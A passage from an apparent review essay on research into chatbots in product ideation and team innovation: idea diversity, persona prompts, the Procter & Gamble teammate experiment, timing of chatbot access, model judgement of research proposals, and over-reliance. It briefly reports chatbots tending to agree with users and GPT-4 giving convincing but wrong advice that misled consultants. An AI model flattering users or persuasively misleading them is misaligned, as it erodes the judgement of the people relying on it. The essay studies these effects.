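| Gemini Pro 2.0 (February 2025) | 0.752 | 89% |
| GPT-4o solving problems that students had chosen | 0.739 | 82% |
| GPT-4o with random design constraints | 0.735 | 80% |
| GPT-4o with a step-by-step prompt | 0.698 | 60% |
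| GPT-4o with an ordinary prompt | 0.679 | 50% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 0.585 | 0% |
| o3-mini (January 2025) | 0.495 | Gap widened |

Changing the model made a large difference, but newer models were not always better. OpenAI's o3-mini came last because a disproportionate number of its ideas were desk organisers, and GPT-4o from August 2024 scored lower than GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024. Terwiesch and colleagues see an overall improvement with time. The later results for GPT-5.6 make this doubtful, although they come from a different task and measure.

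Pooling 25 ideas each from GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro 2.0, DeepSeek R1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 came closest to matching the students' range of ideas, and the small remaining gap could be due to chance. However, the pool scored only 0.007 higher than GPT-4 Turbo alone, so its main advantage is that a firm doesn't have to find out which model has the widest range.

The personas were short descriptions of imaginary students, such as a nursing student who works night shifts, which the model had to adopt before it wrote ideas. The design constraints were requirements such as making a product fold flat enough for an envelope. Both changed the model's starting point in a way that was relevant to the task. Putting a random Shakespeare sonnet in the prompt barely helped (0.686). Outlandish personas, such as a time traveller or a sentient cloud, produced less diverse ideas than ordinary students with varied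 lives.

Personas can also make ideas more alike. In the circular-economy data, this happened in all four comparisons of GPT-4's ideas with and without random personas. In one comparison of problems, similarity rose from 0.47 to 0.56. A firm should therefore check its own results before assuming that personas will help.

Some other obvious remedies failed. When the researchers told GPT-4o to make each of 100 ideas bolder, and then bolder again, diversity fell to 0.575, partly because it added a scent to many of the products. Raising GPT-4o's temperature from 0 to 1, which makes it choose unlikely words more often, increased diversity from 0.618 to 0.679, but values above 1 often led to nonsense.

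### Combining personas with steps

Deng and colleagues came up with the only method here that clearly produced more diverse ideas than people did. They gave each session a different starting point by using ordinary personas drawn at random from a public collection. Within each session, the model listed ten short titles, then made them bolder and more different from one another before describing the products in full. This prompt counteracts fixation because a short title gives the model less detail to repeat.

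The table shows how many combinations of goal, need and product form about 990 ideas covered. The 99 people covered 208.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 89 | 63 | 68 |
| Step-by-step | 162 | 135 | 144 |
| Personas of fitness entrepreneurs | 164 | 196 | 172 |
| Ordinary personas | 208 | 215 | 198 |
| Ordinary personas, step-by-step | 264 | 274 | 263 |

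Ordinary personas worked better than famous entrepreneurs with all three models, though the gap was smaller with the newer two. Deng and colleagues suggest that texts often mention such entrepreneurs together, so their names lead the model to similar ideas. People who used the step-by-step method, listing ten short ideas and then revising them, covered slightly fewer combinations than people who wrote their ideas one at a time.

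The comparison slightly favors the combined method, because the model wrote all ten ideas at once and could adjust them to one another, while the 99 people submitted theirs in sequence. When the model also worked in sequence, the combined method still produced the most diverse ideas, but its lead over personas alone shrank.

### Generating more ideas

A firm could also accept that a model's ideas are similar to each other and ask for many more of them. Terwiesch and colleagues measured the distance (1 minus the similarity) from each of the 200 student ideas to the nearest GPT-4o idea. The average distance fell from 0.546 with 100 GPT-4o ideas to 0.478 with 1,000. For the student idea farthest from any GPT-4o idea, the distance fell only from 0.762 to 0.711.

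The researchers describe this as approaching human coverage, which seems generous. They don't report how closely a second class of students would have matched the first, so there is no human level to compare it with. Generating ten times as many ideas reduced the average distance by only 0.07. If the next tenfold increase did the same, the distance would still be about 0.41 with 10,000 ideas.

### What the missing ideas are worth

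Lost variety costs a firm money only if the missing ideas include good ones. In the product study, the further a student's idea was from anything GPT-4 had suggested, the less people wanted to buy it, with purchase intent about 3 points lower for each extra 0.1 of distance. Terwiesch and colleagues also split all 400 ideas at the median for purchase intent and for novelty. The students and GPT-4 each had 48 ideas in the upper half on both measures. GPT-4 had more ideas that were popular but familiar (74 against 30), while the students had more that were novel but unpopular (69 against 34).

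So for a $50 product, a firm would probably have rejected many of the ideas that GPT-4 missed. This may not be true of radical inventions, because customers can hardly judge their value from a paragraph. Neither research team had customers rate the more varied ideas produced with personas and constraints, so it is unclear whether these remedies would recover the students' good unusual ideas or mostly the ones that nobody wanted to buy.

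## Can one person with a chatbot match a team?

Companies often develop new products in teams, because few employees know both what the firm can make and what customers will buy. If a chatbot can supply the knowledge an employee lacks, a firm could put fewer people on each project. In the Procter & Gamble experiment, the main test of this idea, individuals with a chatbot wrote proposals about as good as those of pairs without one, but the pairs were better at picking their best idea. In two smaller experiments, people did more original work with a human partner than with a chatbot.

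### Four ways to work on the same problem

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, who also led the study of BCG's consultants, ran the experiment with colleagues between May and July 2024. The journal *Organization Science* published *The Cybernetic Teammate* online in June 2026. The 791 participants came from four of Procter & Gamble's businesses (baby care, feminine care, grooming and oral care) in Europe and the Americas. Just over half worked in research and development (R&D), and the rest had commercial jobs.

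The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, with or without a chatbot. Each pair had one R&D and one commercial specialist, because the company's early product development usually happens in very small teams that mix the two. Partners met over Microsoft Teams, where one shared a screen and submitted the joint proposal. Everyone worked on a real problem from their own business unit. The problem could concern the product itself, packaging, communication or display in shops. The best proposals would go to the unit's leaders, so participants had a reason to try hard.

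The chatbot ran on GPT-4, or on GPT-4o at the July workshop. People who had it received an hour of training in prompting and a list of suggested prompts. Only 38% used the suggestions, and they did no better than those who wrote their own. Procter & Gamble made gifts to Harvard Business School, which helped fund the study, and one of the researchers was a paid consultant to the company until 2022.

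### Quality of the proposals

The table compares the 550 proposals. Quality and emotions are in SDs relative to individuals without a chatbot.

| | Individuals | Pairs | Individuals with a chatbot | Pairs with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of proposals | 154 | 115 | 155 | 126 |
| Quality | 0 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Share in the top tenth | 5.8% | 9.5% | 7.7% | 15.0% |
| Average length in words | 381 | 412 | 886 | 925 |
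| Change in positive emotions | 0 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| Change in negative emotions | 0 | 0.14 | −0.23 | −0.24 |

Pairs without a chatbot did better than individuals without one, as the company expected. Individuals with a chatbot scored 0.13 SD higher than those pairs, but that difference could easily be chance. The published standard errors imply a 95% interval from about −0.09 to 0.35, so individuals with a chatbot probably did not do much worse than the pairs and may have done clearly better.

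Pairs gained less from the chatbot than individuals did. Pairs with the chatbot scored 0.15 SD higher than pairs without it. If the chatbot had no effect on pairs, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 24% of the time.

Pairs with a chatbot were 2.6 times as likely as individuals without one to write a proposal in the top tenth, and no other group differed significantly from those individuals. But the shares in the table correspond to only 19 top proposals from the pairs and 9 from the individuals, and the pairs' lead over the other two groups could be due to chance. Top proposals were not a main focus of the researchers' preregistered plan.

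If two employees with chatbots work separately, and each has a 7.7% chance of writing a top-tenth proposal, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − 0.077)², or 15%, the same as for a pair with a chatbot. With the same staff, the company would have done about as well by splitting up the pairs, as long as somebody could tell which of the two proposals was better.

### Technical and commercial proposals

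The judges also rated, on a seven-point scale, how technical each proposal was. Among individuals without a chatbot, R&D staff wrote more technical proposals and commercial staff wrote more market-oriented ones. With a chatbot, this difference disappeared. Technical and commercial proposals scored about equally well, so this change does not explain why quality rose.

Pairs without a chatbot tended to write either a technical or a commercial proposal, perhaps because one partner dominated. Pairs with a chatbot wrote more proposals that fell in between. The bimodality coefficient, which is higher when scores gather around two separate peaks, was 0.564 without a chatbot and 0.482 with one. Evenly spread scores would give 0.556, so the two peaks were not very pronounced even without a chatbot.

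The chatbot helped both people who rarely work on new products and those who regularly do. Less experienced people working alone with a chatbot scored 0.32 SD higher than similar colleagues without one. An equally inexperienced partner added almost nothing (0.02 SD), whereas pairs with at least one regular product developer scored 0.31 SD higher than such developers working alone. The estimate for inexperienced pairs is very imprecise, but it makes sense that a colleague is most useful when one of the two knows the job.

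*The Cybernetic Teammate* interprets the narrower gap between specialists as a sign that the chatbot spreads expertise across departments. The gap may also have narrowed because people who use the same model produce similar work. Proposals written with the chatbot were more similar in meaning, and many participants handed in mostly its text. A commercial specialist can submit a technically sound proposal this way without learning anything about the technology.

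To measure how much of the chatbot's text participants kept, the researchers counted the submitted sentences that were at least 90% similar to something the chatbot had written, leaving out sentences that came from the participants' own prompts. A large share of participants took more than 75% of their proposal from the chatbot. Others kept none of its text and used it only to find or check ideas.

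### Emotions and confidence

Participants rated their emotions before and after the task. Enthusiasm, energy and excitement rose more among people with a chatbot than among individuals without one, and anxiety, frustration and distress fell more. Pairs without a chatbot also became more positive than individuals without one, but less so than people who had a chatbot. The researchers conclude that the chatbot provided some of the emotional benefit of working with a colleague.

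Disappointment may explain part of this. Participants had joined a company programme to learn about generative AI, but half of them spent the day without it. The researchers took the first rating after assigning people to groups, so it would have captured an immediate reaction but not boredom or regret that set in later. One pleasant day with a new tool is also weak evidence of how people would feel after a year of working with it instead of a colleague.

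People with the chatbot were in better moods but were less likely to expect a place in the top tenth. Perhaps they found it hard to judge work they had not written themselves.

### Choosing among five ideas

Participants had to write exactly five ideas before choosing one, so the researchers could examine writing and choosing separately. The chatbot raised the average quality of the five ideas. It did not narrow the spread in quality here, since the gap between a participant's best and worst ideas was about the same in all four groups.

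The chatbot did not help people choose their best idea. Pairs without a chatbot picked it about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for people with one, whether alone or in pairs. Picking at random would succeed 20% of the time. With groups of this size, the 13-point difference between pairs with and without a chatbot has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the true difference could be very small.

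A rough calculation suggests how much a poorer choice lowers the quality of the chosen idea. Suppose that the quality of ideas follows a bell curve and that people who miss the best of their five ideas pick one of the other four at random. Someone who picks the best idea half the time then ends up, on average, with one 0.44 SD above the mean. With a success rate of 37%, the chosen idea is 0.25 SD above the mean. A chatbot would have to improve the average idea by about 0.19 SD to make up for the poorer choice. The true loss is probably smaller, because people who miss their best idea are more likely to pick the second best than the worst. At Procter & Gamble, the chatbot improved the average idea by more than 0.19 SD, and the ideas that people with a chatbot chose were better than those that others chose.

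The researchers suggest that a chatbot tends to agree with its user, whereas a colleague raises objections. People may also understand an idea less well if they did not think of it themselves. Neither explanation has been tested, and participants may not have asked the chatbot to help them choose. Pairs with a chatbot were no better at choosing ideas than individuals with one. A firm might do better to give the list of ideas to someone who did not help write it.

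### Did the chatbot replace a colleague?

The researchers estimate that roughly 60% of the chatbot's benefit to individuals came from doing what a colleague would otherwise do. The chatbot added 0.37 SD for individuals but only 0.15 SD for pairs. The researchers attribute 0.15 SD to help that should be useful to both, such as drafting text, and the remaining 0.22 SD, about 60% of 0.37, to things that partners already do for each other.

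They call this split indicative, and the data are too imprecise to support a stronger claim. If a colleague and a chatbot contributed entirely different things, pairs with a chatbot should have gained about 0.62 SD (0.24 + 0.37, summed before rounding), but they gained 0.39 SD. The shortfall of 0.23 SD suggests that the two contributions overlap. Its 95% interval, calculated from the published standard errors, runs from about −0.10 to 0.55, so the experiment cannot rule out that a chatbot replaces nothing a colleague does. Two strangers sharing one screen and one chatbot for a day may also use it badly, which would produce a shortfall without any overlap.

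Judges may also have given credit for detail, since proposals written with the chatbot were over 500 words longer than the others, more than twice their length. The researchers reply that among people without a chatbot, longer proposals did not score higher. But those proposals were only a few hundred words long, so they are weak evidence of how judges react to 900 words. The researchers' better argument is that the chatbot had already improved the five initial ideas before anybody wrote a full proposal. The rewording test by Terwiesch and colleagues also suggests that polish alone adds little, at least when customers are the judges. Limiting the length of proposals in all four groups would have settled the question.

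Only the groups with a chatbot received the hour of training, so the experiment measures the combined effect of the tool and the training. The training probably explains only a small part of the gain, since the overview added little on BCG's shoe task.

The comparison may be unfair to human teams because the partners were mostly strangers who worked together for one day. Colleagues who have worked together for years know whom to ask and which projects failed. The researchers say their pairs resemble temporary teams more than established ones. They also cite an earlier laboratory study in which teams did worse with an AI partner that outperformed people at the task, because trust and coordination suffered.

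### When a human partner was better

Clin Lai, Roger Beaty and two colleagues compared 68 pairs of people with 72 people who worked with GPT-4o, in an article that *Computers in Human Behavior* published online in 2026. The participants thought of unusual uses for objects and wrote short stories, and partners took turns responding first. According to *Creative or Uncreative Partner*, the preprint of the article, the apparent advantage of working with AI came mainly from GPT-4o's wordiness. People's own contributions were less creative when their partner was GPT-4o than when it was another person.

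In an interview with McAuliffe (2026), published as *Q&A*, Beaty said that human pairs produced more diverse ideas and that the benefit of a human partner grew as the work went on. Lai said they chose pairs as the comparison because a chatbot takes part in a conversation much as another person would. The study had no group of people working alone, so it shows that GPT-4o was a worse partner than a person, but not whether it was worse than having no partner.

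PsyPost's *Humans still beat AI at one key creative task, new study finds* describes a similar result from Min Tang and colleagues' study of 202 university students in Germany, most of them in business-related subjects. Pairs of students had more original ideas than students who worked with ChatGPT or searched the web.

The evidence is mixed. In a pilot experiment, 62 people thought of unusual uses for objects with either another person or GPT-4, under the same time limit. Their answers were about equally original in both cases.

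### Making advertisements with an AI agent

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) chose a task closer to paid work. In October 2024 they recruited 2,234 Americans online to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. Each person had 40 minutes to work with a randomly assigned partner, either another participant or an AI agent, a program that can carry out actions as well as chat. The agent ran on GPT-4o and shared an online workspace with the person, where it could write text and choose or generate pictures, but only the person could submit an advertisement. Participants weren't told what kind of partner they had until the end, but about 95% of those with the agent had already guessed.

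People with the agent submitted 5.8 advertisements each, 50% more than the 3.9 per person in human pairs. But a human pair together submitted 7.6, so a firm that replaced one member of each pair with the agent would get about a quarter fewer advertisements from half the staff.

Even the 50% gain may overstate what the agent contributed. Ju and Aral did not test people working alone without AI, and human pairs had to agree on every submission. Such a person might also have submitted more than 3.9 advertisements, because they had nobody to consult.

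Other people then rated the advertisements on a seven-point scale. Those made with the agent scored 0.32 points higher for text and 0.14 points lower for pictures, and their texts were more alike. Raters were equally likely to say that they would click on either kind.

Ju and Aral ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X in early 2025, where users saw them 4.9 million times. Viewers clicked on advertisements made by one person with the agent about as often as on those made by two people, and the data make a difference of more than about 6% unlikely. This evidence is rare because it comes from customers' behaviour rather than judges' scores. The pictures may have improved since then, because newer models handle images better.

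People with the agent also sent 56% more messages, with more instructions and less small talk, and did much less of the editing themselves. Those who had the agent do more of the writing ended up with better text but less varied advertisements. The abstract says that task-oriented messages "produced" more and better advertisements. This is too strong, because participants chose how to communicate, and within the agent group, those who sent a larger share of such messages submitted hardly any more advertisements.

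An AI partner's personality can matter too. In *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration* (2025), Ju and Aral analysed the 1,258 people who had worked with an agent. Each agent had been randomly instructed to show high or low levels of five personality traits, such as conscientiousness and agreeableness. Despite the title, the three largest effects were negative. The worst combination, an extraverted person and a highly conscientious agent, lowered quality by 0.39 SD, about as much as the chatbot raised it at Procter & Gamble. In all three combinations the agent questioned its partner slightly less, which may explain the losses. The people's personalities were not randomly assigned, so training a person to behave differently might not have the same effect.

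### Why the results conflict

The studies measured different things, but that doesn't fully explain their different results. Lai and Beaty mainly studied how original and varied people's ideas were, while the main score at Procter & Gamble was for overall quality. However, the company's judges also rated proposals written with the chatbot as more novel. Only the feasibility scores did not differ significantly.

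How the studies treated length may matter more. Lai and Beaty traced the apparent advantage of AI to the number of words it produced. In the Procter & Gamble study, judges scored proposals of very different lengths as written. If judges find longer answers more creative, some of the chatbot's benefit there would also come from length. But the initial ideas also improved, which suggests that length doesn't explain all of the benefit.

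The studies also differ in whose work they scored. The Procter & Gamble study scored the whole proposal, whether the participant or the chatbot had written it, which is reasonable if the company only wants a good proposal. Lai and Beaty also looked at the person's own contribution, which got worse. Both results can be true, since a chatbot can improve the joint product while its user adds less to it.

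A chatbot came closer to replacing a colleague in product development than in the creativity tests, possibly because partners help in different ways in the two tasks. A commercial specialist working on a new nappy needs to know something about materials, and a model trained on large amounts of text can supply much of that general knowledge. Anyone can think of a new use for a brick, so a partner helps by contributing different associations. The research on diversity found that language models tend to return common associations.

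How people work with a chatbot also matters. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), 486 people looked for new uses for everyday objects, with one of four kinds of chatbot or none. A chatbot that rewrote people's ideas raised their quality but made them less diverse. One that asked questions to make people think also raised quality, but without reducing diversity. Procter & Gamble's employees could use the chatbot either way, and many let it write most of the proposal.

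Finally, the participants differed. Procter & Gamble's staff had worked there for about 11 years on average and hoped to impress the company's leaders. Tang and colleagues tested students, and Ju and Aral recruited people online for a single session. Experienced staff may be better at telling a chatbot what they need, but they may also have more to offer one another. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the same professionals both a product problem and a creativity test, with a person or a chatbot as partner, while holding answer length and the amount of training constant.

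## At which stage of a project does a chatbot help?

A chatbot can write twenty product ideas in seconds, which leaves a company with the harder job of choosing which one to develop. At Procter & Gamble, people with a chatbot were no better at choosing among ideas than people without one. A chatbot's value may therefore depend on whether it supplies ideas before or after a team makes its choice.

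### Five schedules for the same chatbot

*Too Late to Prune* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in February and March 2026 with 444 students at a large public university in China. Each team of three had 40 minutes to combine two everyday objects, such as shoes and a map, into one or more new products. Teams had 15 minutes to list as many ideas as they could (the search stage), then 15 minutes to pick the best ideas and develop them (the selection stage), and finally 10 minutes to check and submit their work.

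The researchers randomly assigned 148 teams to five groups. Four of the groups could use a chatbot during search only, during selection only, throughout, or never. The fifth had it during search, with a note under every answer that the output might be inaccurate and that the team should discuss it. The chatbot ran on the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2. Teammates shared a text chat, but only the person who asked the chatbot a question saw the answer.

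Four raters with experience in industrial design or innovation management scored every proposal without knowing the team's schedule. Originality made up 70% of the creativity score, and fit with the task and level of detail made up 15% each. Each team's score was the average of its proposals' scores.

| Access to the chatbot | Ideas written down by the end of search | Proposals submitted | Share of final text from before selection | Creativity score |
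|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 3.9 | 2.1 | 22% | 4.39 |
| Search only | 19.8 | 2.9 | 71% | 4.88 |
| Search only, with warning | 13.6 | 2.2 | 51% | 4.71 |
| Selection only | 3.8 | 3.6 | 5% | 4.52 |
| Throughout | 12.5 | 2.5 | 32% | 4.87 |

Teams that had the chatbot for 15 minutes during search scored 0.62 SD higher on creativity than teams that had it for 15 minutes during selection, although both groups asked it about 14 questions. Compared with teams that never had it, access during search raised creativity by 0.83 SD. Access during selection raised it by 0.21 SD, which could easily be due to chance. Access throughout was no better than access during search alone.

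The evidence that early access is better than no access is stronger than the evidence for a difference between early and late access. If timing made no difference, a gap as large as the one between early and late access would arise by chance about 2% of the time. But the researchers compared the groups in eight ways, and the strictest corrections for this raise the figure to about 10%.

### What late users did

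Teams that had the chatbot during search entered the selection stage with about 20 ideas instead of 4, then discarded most of them. Nearly all the 20 came from the chatbot. The number of ideas members wrote themselves fell from 3.9 to 1.3, so the chatbot also replaced some of their own thinking.

Teams that got the chatbot only during selection (late users) started that stage with the same four ideas as teams without one, but they hardly used them and searched for new ones instead. They devoted 29% of their requests to new ideas, compared with 11% among teams that had used the chatbot from the start (early users), even though both groups had the same chatbot with the same instructions at that stage. Late users also submitted 73% more proposals than teams without a chatbot, but the proposals were not detectably better on average. For late users, 9.6% of the chatbot's ideas and passages went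 into submissions without ever appearing in the team's chat, compared with 3.9% for early users.

These teams had a reason to submit more proposals, because Huang and colleagues had told everyone that experts would judge mainly creativity and feasibility but also, to a lesser extent, quantity. The main score was an average, so an extra proposal added no points of its own. If each proposal had earned just 0.1 points, late users would have done significantly better than teams without a chatbot.

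A firm that develops only its best idea would look at each team's best proposal instead. Late users' best proposals scored 0.43 points higher than those of teams without a chatbot. Early users' best proposals scored only 0.22 points higher than late users', a difference that could be chance. Late access therefore seems useful to a firm that has someone other than the team choose the best proposal.

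### Why late ideas are worth less

The researchers explain the result with a mathematical model in which a team writes some ideas, keeps the best few and divides its remaining time equally among them. If the chatbot supplies ideas during search, the team compares them with its other ideas before choosing. The team accepts later ideas without comparing them, because comparing takes time that it could spend on developing proposals, and that time becomes more valuable as the deadline approaches. In the researchers' numerical example, a team compares a new idea with its existing ones only if at least about half of the selection stage is left.

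The advantage of early over late access, in average quality per proposal, is then

early − late = screening premium + dilution of quality + dilution of development time

The screening premium is the gain from choosing among more ideas. Suppose idea quality follows a bell curve with mean 0 and SD 1, the chatbot's ideas are as good as the team's, and the team keeps three. The best 3 of 4 ideas average about 0.34 and the best 3 of 20 average about 1.47, so the premium for choosing from 20 ideas instead of 4 is 1.13 SD.

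Unscreened ideas can lower the average quality of the chosen ideas. If someone who uses a chatbot late in a project adds two unscreened ideas, each with an expected quality of 0, the average falls from 0.343 to 0.206.

The team now has to split its development time among five proposals instead of three. In the researchers' numerical example, development adds quality equal to 0.8 times the square root of a proposal's share of the time, so each proposal would gain 0.46 if there were three and 0.36 if there were five. The chatbot can make up for this loss of 0.10 by helping to write the proposals, but in this example its help would have to be equivalent to two thirds of the team's own development time.

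The three terms add up to 1.37, and the screening premium makes up more than four fifths of the total. These figures hold only if the team can recognise its best ideas. If the team's opinions correlate at only 0.2 with true quality, about as weakly as in the brainstorming experiment by Girotra and colleagues, the premium falls to a fifth of its size, or 0.23.

The data fit the model only in part. Late users mostly replaced their first ideas instead of adding to them. According to the model, they should have done worse than teams without a chatbot, because they lost the benefit of having chosen among their own ideas. They did no worse, and proposals that dated from the search stage scored no higher than later ones. Teams may have chosen badly among their own ideas, in which case the screening premium can hardly explain the whole gain from early access. Early users may also have benefited from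 having more time to work on what the chatbot gave them. Compared with teams without a chatbot, they gained more in detail (0.70 points) than in originality (0.43 points).

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate the effect of choosing from the effect of elapsed time, since every team chose at minute 15. They note that teams with access throughout used the selection stage differently from late users, although both had the chatbot then. This is weak evidence against an effect of time, because the teams with access throughout had also spent longer with the chatbot's ideas. The chatbot also had different instructions at each stage, which were to supply as many ideas as possible during search and to help refine and evaluate them during selection. The researchers suggest an experiment that independently varies when teams choose and when they get the chatbot.

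Both explanations suggest giving a team the chatbot while it is still collecting ideas. If that is impossible, the model implies that the team should compare a late idea with those already chosen before adding it to the proposal. The warning against relying on the chatbot was less effective. It cut the share of submitted sentences that closely matched the chatbot's text from 65% to 47%, but did not significantly change creativity.

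### When designers use image generators

An earlier pair of experiments also found that AI helped more at the start. *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied image generators, which turn a written description into a picture, rather than chatbots. The researchers asked 192 students to design a poster promoting a rural county in China, first by developing ideas and then by turning one into a finished design. Random groups could use Stable Diffusion, an image generator, in the first stage, the second, both or neither.

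Three professional designers judged the results on a seven-point scale. Students who had the generator during the first stage scored 0.8 to 1.3 points higher for novelty at the end of that stage, whether or not they were studying design. Some of this gain may be due to their work looking more polished, since those without the generator had only sketches to show.

In the second stage, students from subjects other than design who used the generator improved the novelty of their posters by 0.62 points more than comparable students without it. Design students gained a statistically insignificant 0.24 points and took 57% longer. The difference between the two groups' gains in novelty could also be due to chance, so the evidence that the generator was less useful to design students comes mainly from the extra time they took and their smaller gain in visual complexity.

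A second experiment repeated the test with 120 working designers, who made an advertisement for a farm product with a newer generator, Midjourney V6.1. Access during the first stage raised novelty by 2.7 points. Designers with this early access improved less during the second stage than those without AI but kept a lead of about 1.6 points. Designers who had the generator only in the second stage took about 15 minutes longer and did not produce significantly better work.

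Hou and colleagues blame "expertise fixation", the tendency of experts to stick to methods they have practised for years. A generator that works differently interrupts those methods. Working designers who had the generator in the second stage made 16.3 revisions on average, against 13.0 for those without it. But experts may also revise more because they notice more that needs correcting.

Huang and colleagues see these results as support for their account, because the generator helped before the designers had settled on an idea and slowed experts down afterwards. But the results fit that account only loosely. Most designers kept only one idea with or without the generator, so they had no large set to choose from, and the difficulty in the second stage was in carrying out the design.

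### Thinking first

If the chatbot belongs in the search stage, people still have to decide whether to consult it before or after writing down their own ideas. In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) randomly divided 60 people recruited online into two groups. Everyone had to think of arguments for a health claim, for example that excessive daytime sleepiness raises the risk of certain illnesses. One group could use GPT-4 from the start, while the other had to write at least three arguments first.

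Those who started with GPT-4 ended up closer to its suggestions, with a similarity score of 0.90 against 0.65 for those who had thought first. The study's design partly explains this, because people cannot copy arguments they have not yet seen. The group that thought first also listed more arguments, 5.6 on average against 3.9, but a difference of that size would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Each person's arguments were about equally varied in both groups, and nobody rated their quality.

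The clearer differences were in how people felt about their work. Those who had thought first felt more strongly that the result was theirs (5.0 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale) and rated their own creativity higher. People's confidence in their creativity fell during the task if they started with GPT-4, but barely changed if they thought first.

This result and the fall in teams' own ideas from 3.9 to 1.3 in the product experiment are together a reason to have staff write for a few minutes before they open the chatbot. They would still have its suggestions before they choose. No experiment here has tested that full sequence, so the advice combines results from two quite different tasks.

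### Can a model do the choosing?

A firm that cannot screen hundreds of ideas by hand might use a model instead. Huang and colleagues had ten language models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 Pro, score the same proposals as the human raters. The models' team scores correlated at 0.61 with the human raters' scores, and both panels rated teams with early access above teams without a chatbot. But the models scored early and late users about the same (a difference of −0.08 SD, against 0.59 SD for the human raters).

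The human and model ratings differed partly because the models penalized long lists less. Human raters lowered a team's score by 0.18 points for each additional proposal, and the models lowered it by only 0.06. Adjusting for this, for the amount of AI-written text and for the quality of the writing removed less than a third of the disagreement between the two panels about the same proposals. The human raters did not agree closely with one another, so their average is an imperfect standard. But a firm that used only the models' ratings would have concluded that it did not matter when its teams got the chatbot.

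A model could also advise the people who choose which ideas to pursue. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane et al., 2026) studied this in a field experiment on evaluating early-stage innovations. Such advice can mislead, as it did in the Boston Consulting Group's business case, where GPT-4's convincing reasons led many consultants to choose the wrong brand.

### Two tests of research judgement

The most recent tests of whether models can tell good ideas from bad ones come from research on AI itself, and their results differ. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), published in October, found that the best model did better than human experts at designing experiments. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), published in August, found that every model was worse than human researchers at choosing between proposals.

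*TasteVal* consists of eight research tasks, such as training a small language model as well as possible. The AI model or human expert chose the experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a separate coding program, the same for everyone, ran them. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor. The 24 experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. *TasteVal* compared the AI models with the best human attempt on each task.

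Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much computing time models and experts needed to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average attempt cost $282 with the model and $9,123 with an expert. The most successful attempts mostly combined known methods. The researchers found no newly invented components in 540 final submissions by models, but the experts invented none either.

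In *TASTE*, experienced researchers rated 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, and models had to predict which proposal in each pair the researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher and 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, each model's result has a margin of error of about 10 points. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

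The human figure is inflated because Baig and colleagues kept only pairs on which the raters felt sure and whose scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Before the researchers had talked to each other, their preferences agreed only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68% after they discussed their disagreements in pairs and counted only the judgements they felt sure about. The test also measures only agreement with human taste. Nobody carried out the projects, so some of the models' unpopular choices may have been good ones.

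The two tests conflict less than their results suggest. In *TasteVal*, the researchers chose the problem and the model got a score after each experiment, so it could change course. In *TASTE*, the model had to judge in advance which project was more promising. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of their tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the expert's to 0.54 times. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance, but a drop is what one would expect if models depend on quick feedback.

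Two other tests from November 2026 also found weaknesses in how models choose what to work on, though not the same ones. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that in political economy, the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals written by models with the work of researchers in four areas of computing. The models were better at finding the directions that researchers pursued than at turning them into concrete approaches. Experts who did not know where the proposals came from gave the lowest marks to those that resembled no human paper, so the models' most unusual ideas were mostly not overlooked opportunities.

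Choosing a new product is closer to *TASTE* than to *TasteVal*, because sales figures arrive long after the decision. A firm can get some feedback sooner by asking potential customers. Terwiesch and colleagues had about 20 people rate each idea and about 20 rate a reworded version, and the two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.53. If rewording left the ideas unchanged, one such set would correlate at about 0.73 (the square root of 0.53) with the average opinion of all customers. The top-rated of 20 ideas would then be about 1.36 SD above the mean in customers' opinion. A group whose own opinions correlate at 0.2 with customers' would pick an idea about 0.37 SD above the mean. Purchase intent doesn't always lead to sales, and customers may undervalue radical inventions, but for ordinary consumer products a small panel of customers is probably a better judge than the team that wrote the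 ideas.

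## Why do professionals accept a chatbot's wrong answers?

A firm that uses a chatbot for advice depends on its staff to reject bad suggestions. On BCG's business case, GPT-4 led many consultants to a wrong answer, while most of those without it found the right one. Researchers have studied three possible causes: how much attention people pay when they have a good tool, how much of the work they hand over, and how the model replies when they question it.

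### When trust is a mistake

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting an AI system's incorrect output, or delegating a decision to it when that is inappropriate. Its example is a doctor who adopts an AI diagnosis without comparing it with the patient's symptoms. But checks take time, and anyone who uses an imperfect tool will sometimes accept an error, so an occasional error doesn't by itself make relying on the tool a bad habit. Accepting output is over-reliance only if the user's own judgement, or a check, would have given a better result.

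Suppose that a wrong figure in a report leads to 200 minutes of rework, and that a five-minute check catches 80% of wrong figures. If the chatbot gets 5% of figures wrong, each check saves an average of 8 minutes of rework (0.05 × 0.8 × 200), so skipping it is over-reliance. If the chatbot gets 2% wrong, each check saves 3.2 minutes, which is less than it takes, so skipping it is sensible even though one figure in fifty will be wrong.

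People can also make the opposite mistake of rejecting good output, which is called under-reliance. A firm that counts only the errors its staff let through will push them towards under-reliance. Accepting an answer does not prove that somebody trusts it, since people may follow a system by mistake or to avoid responsibility for a decision.

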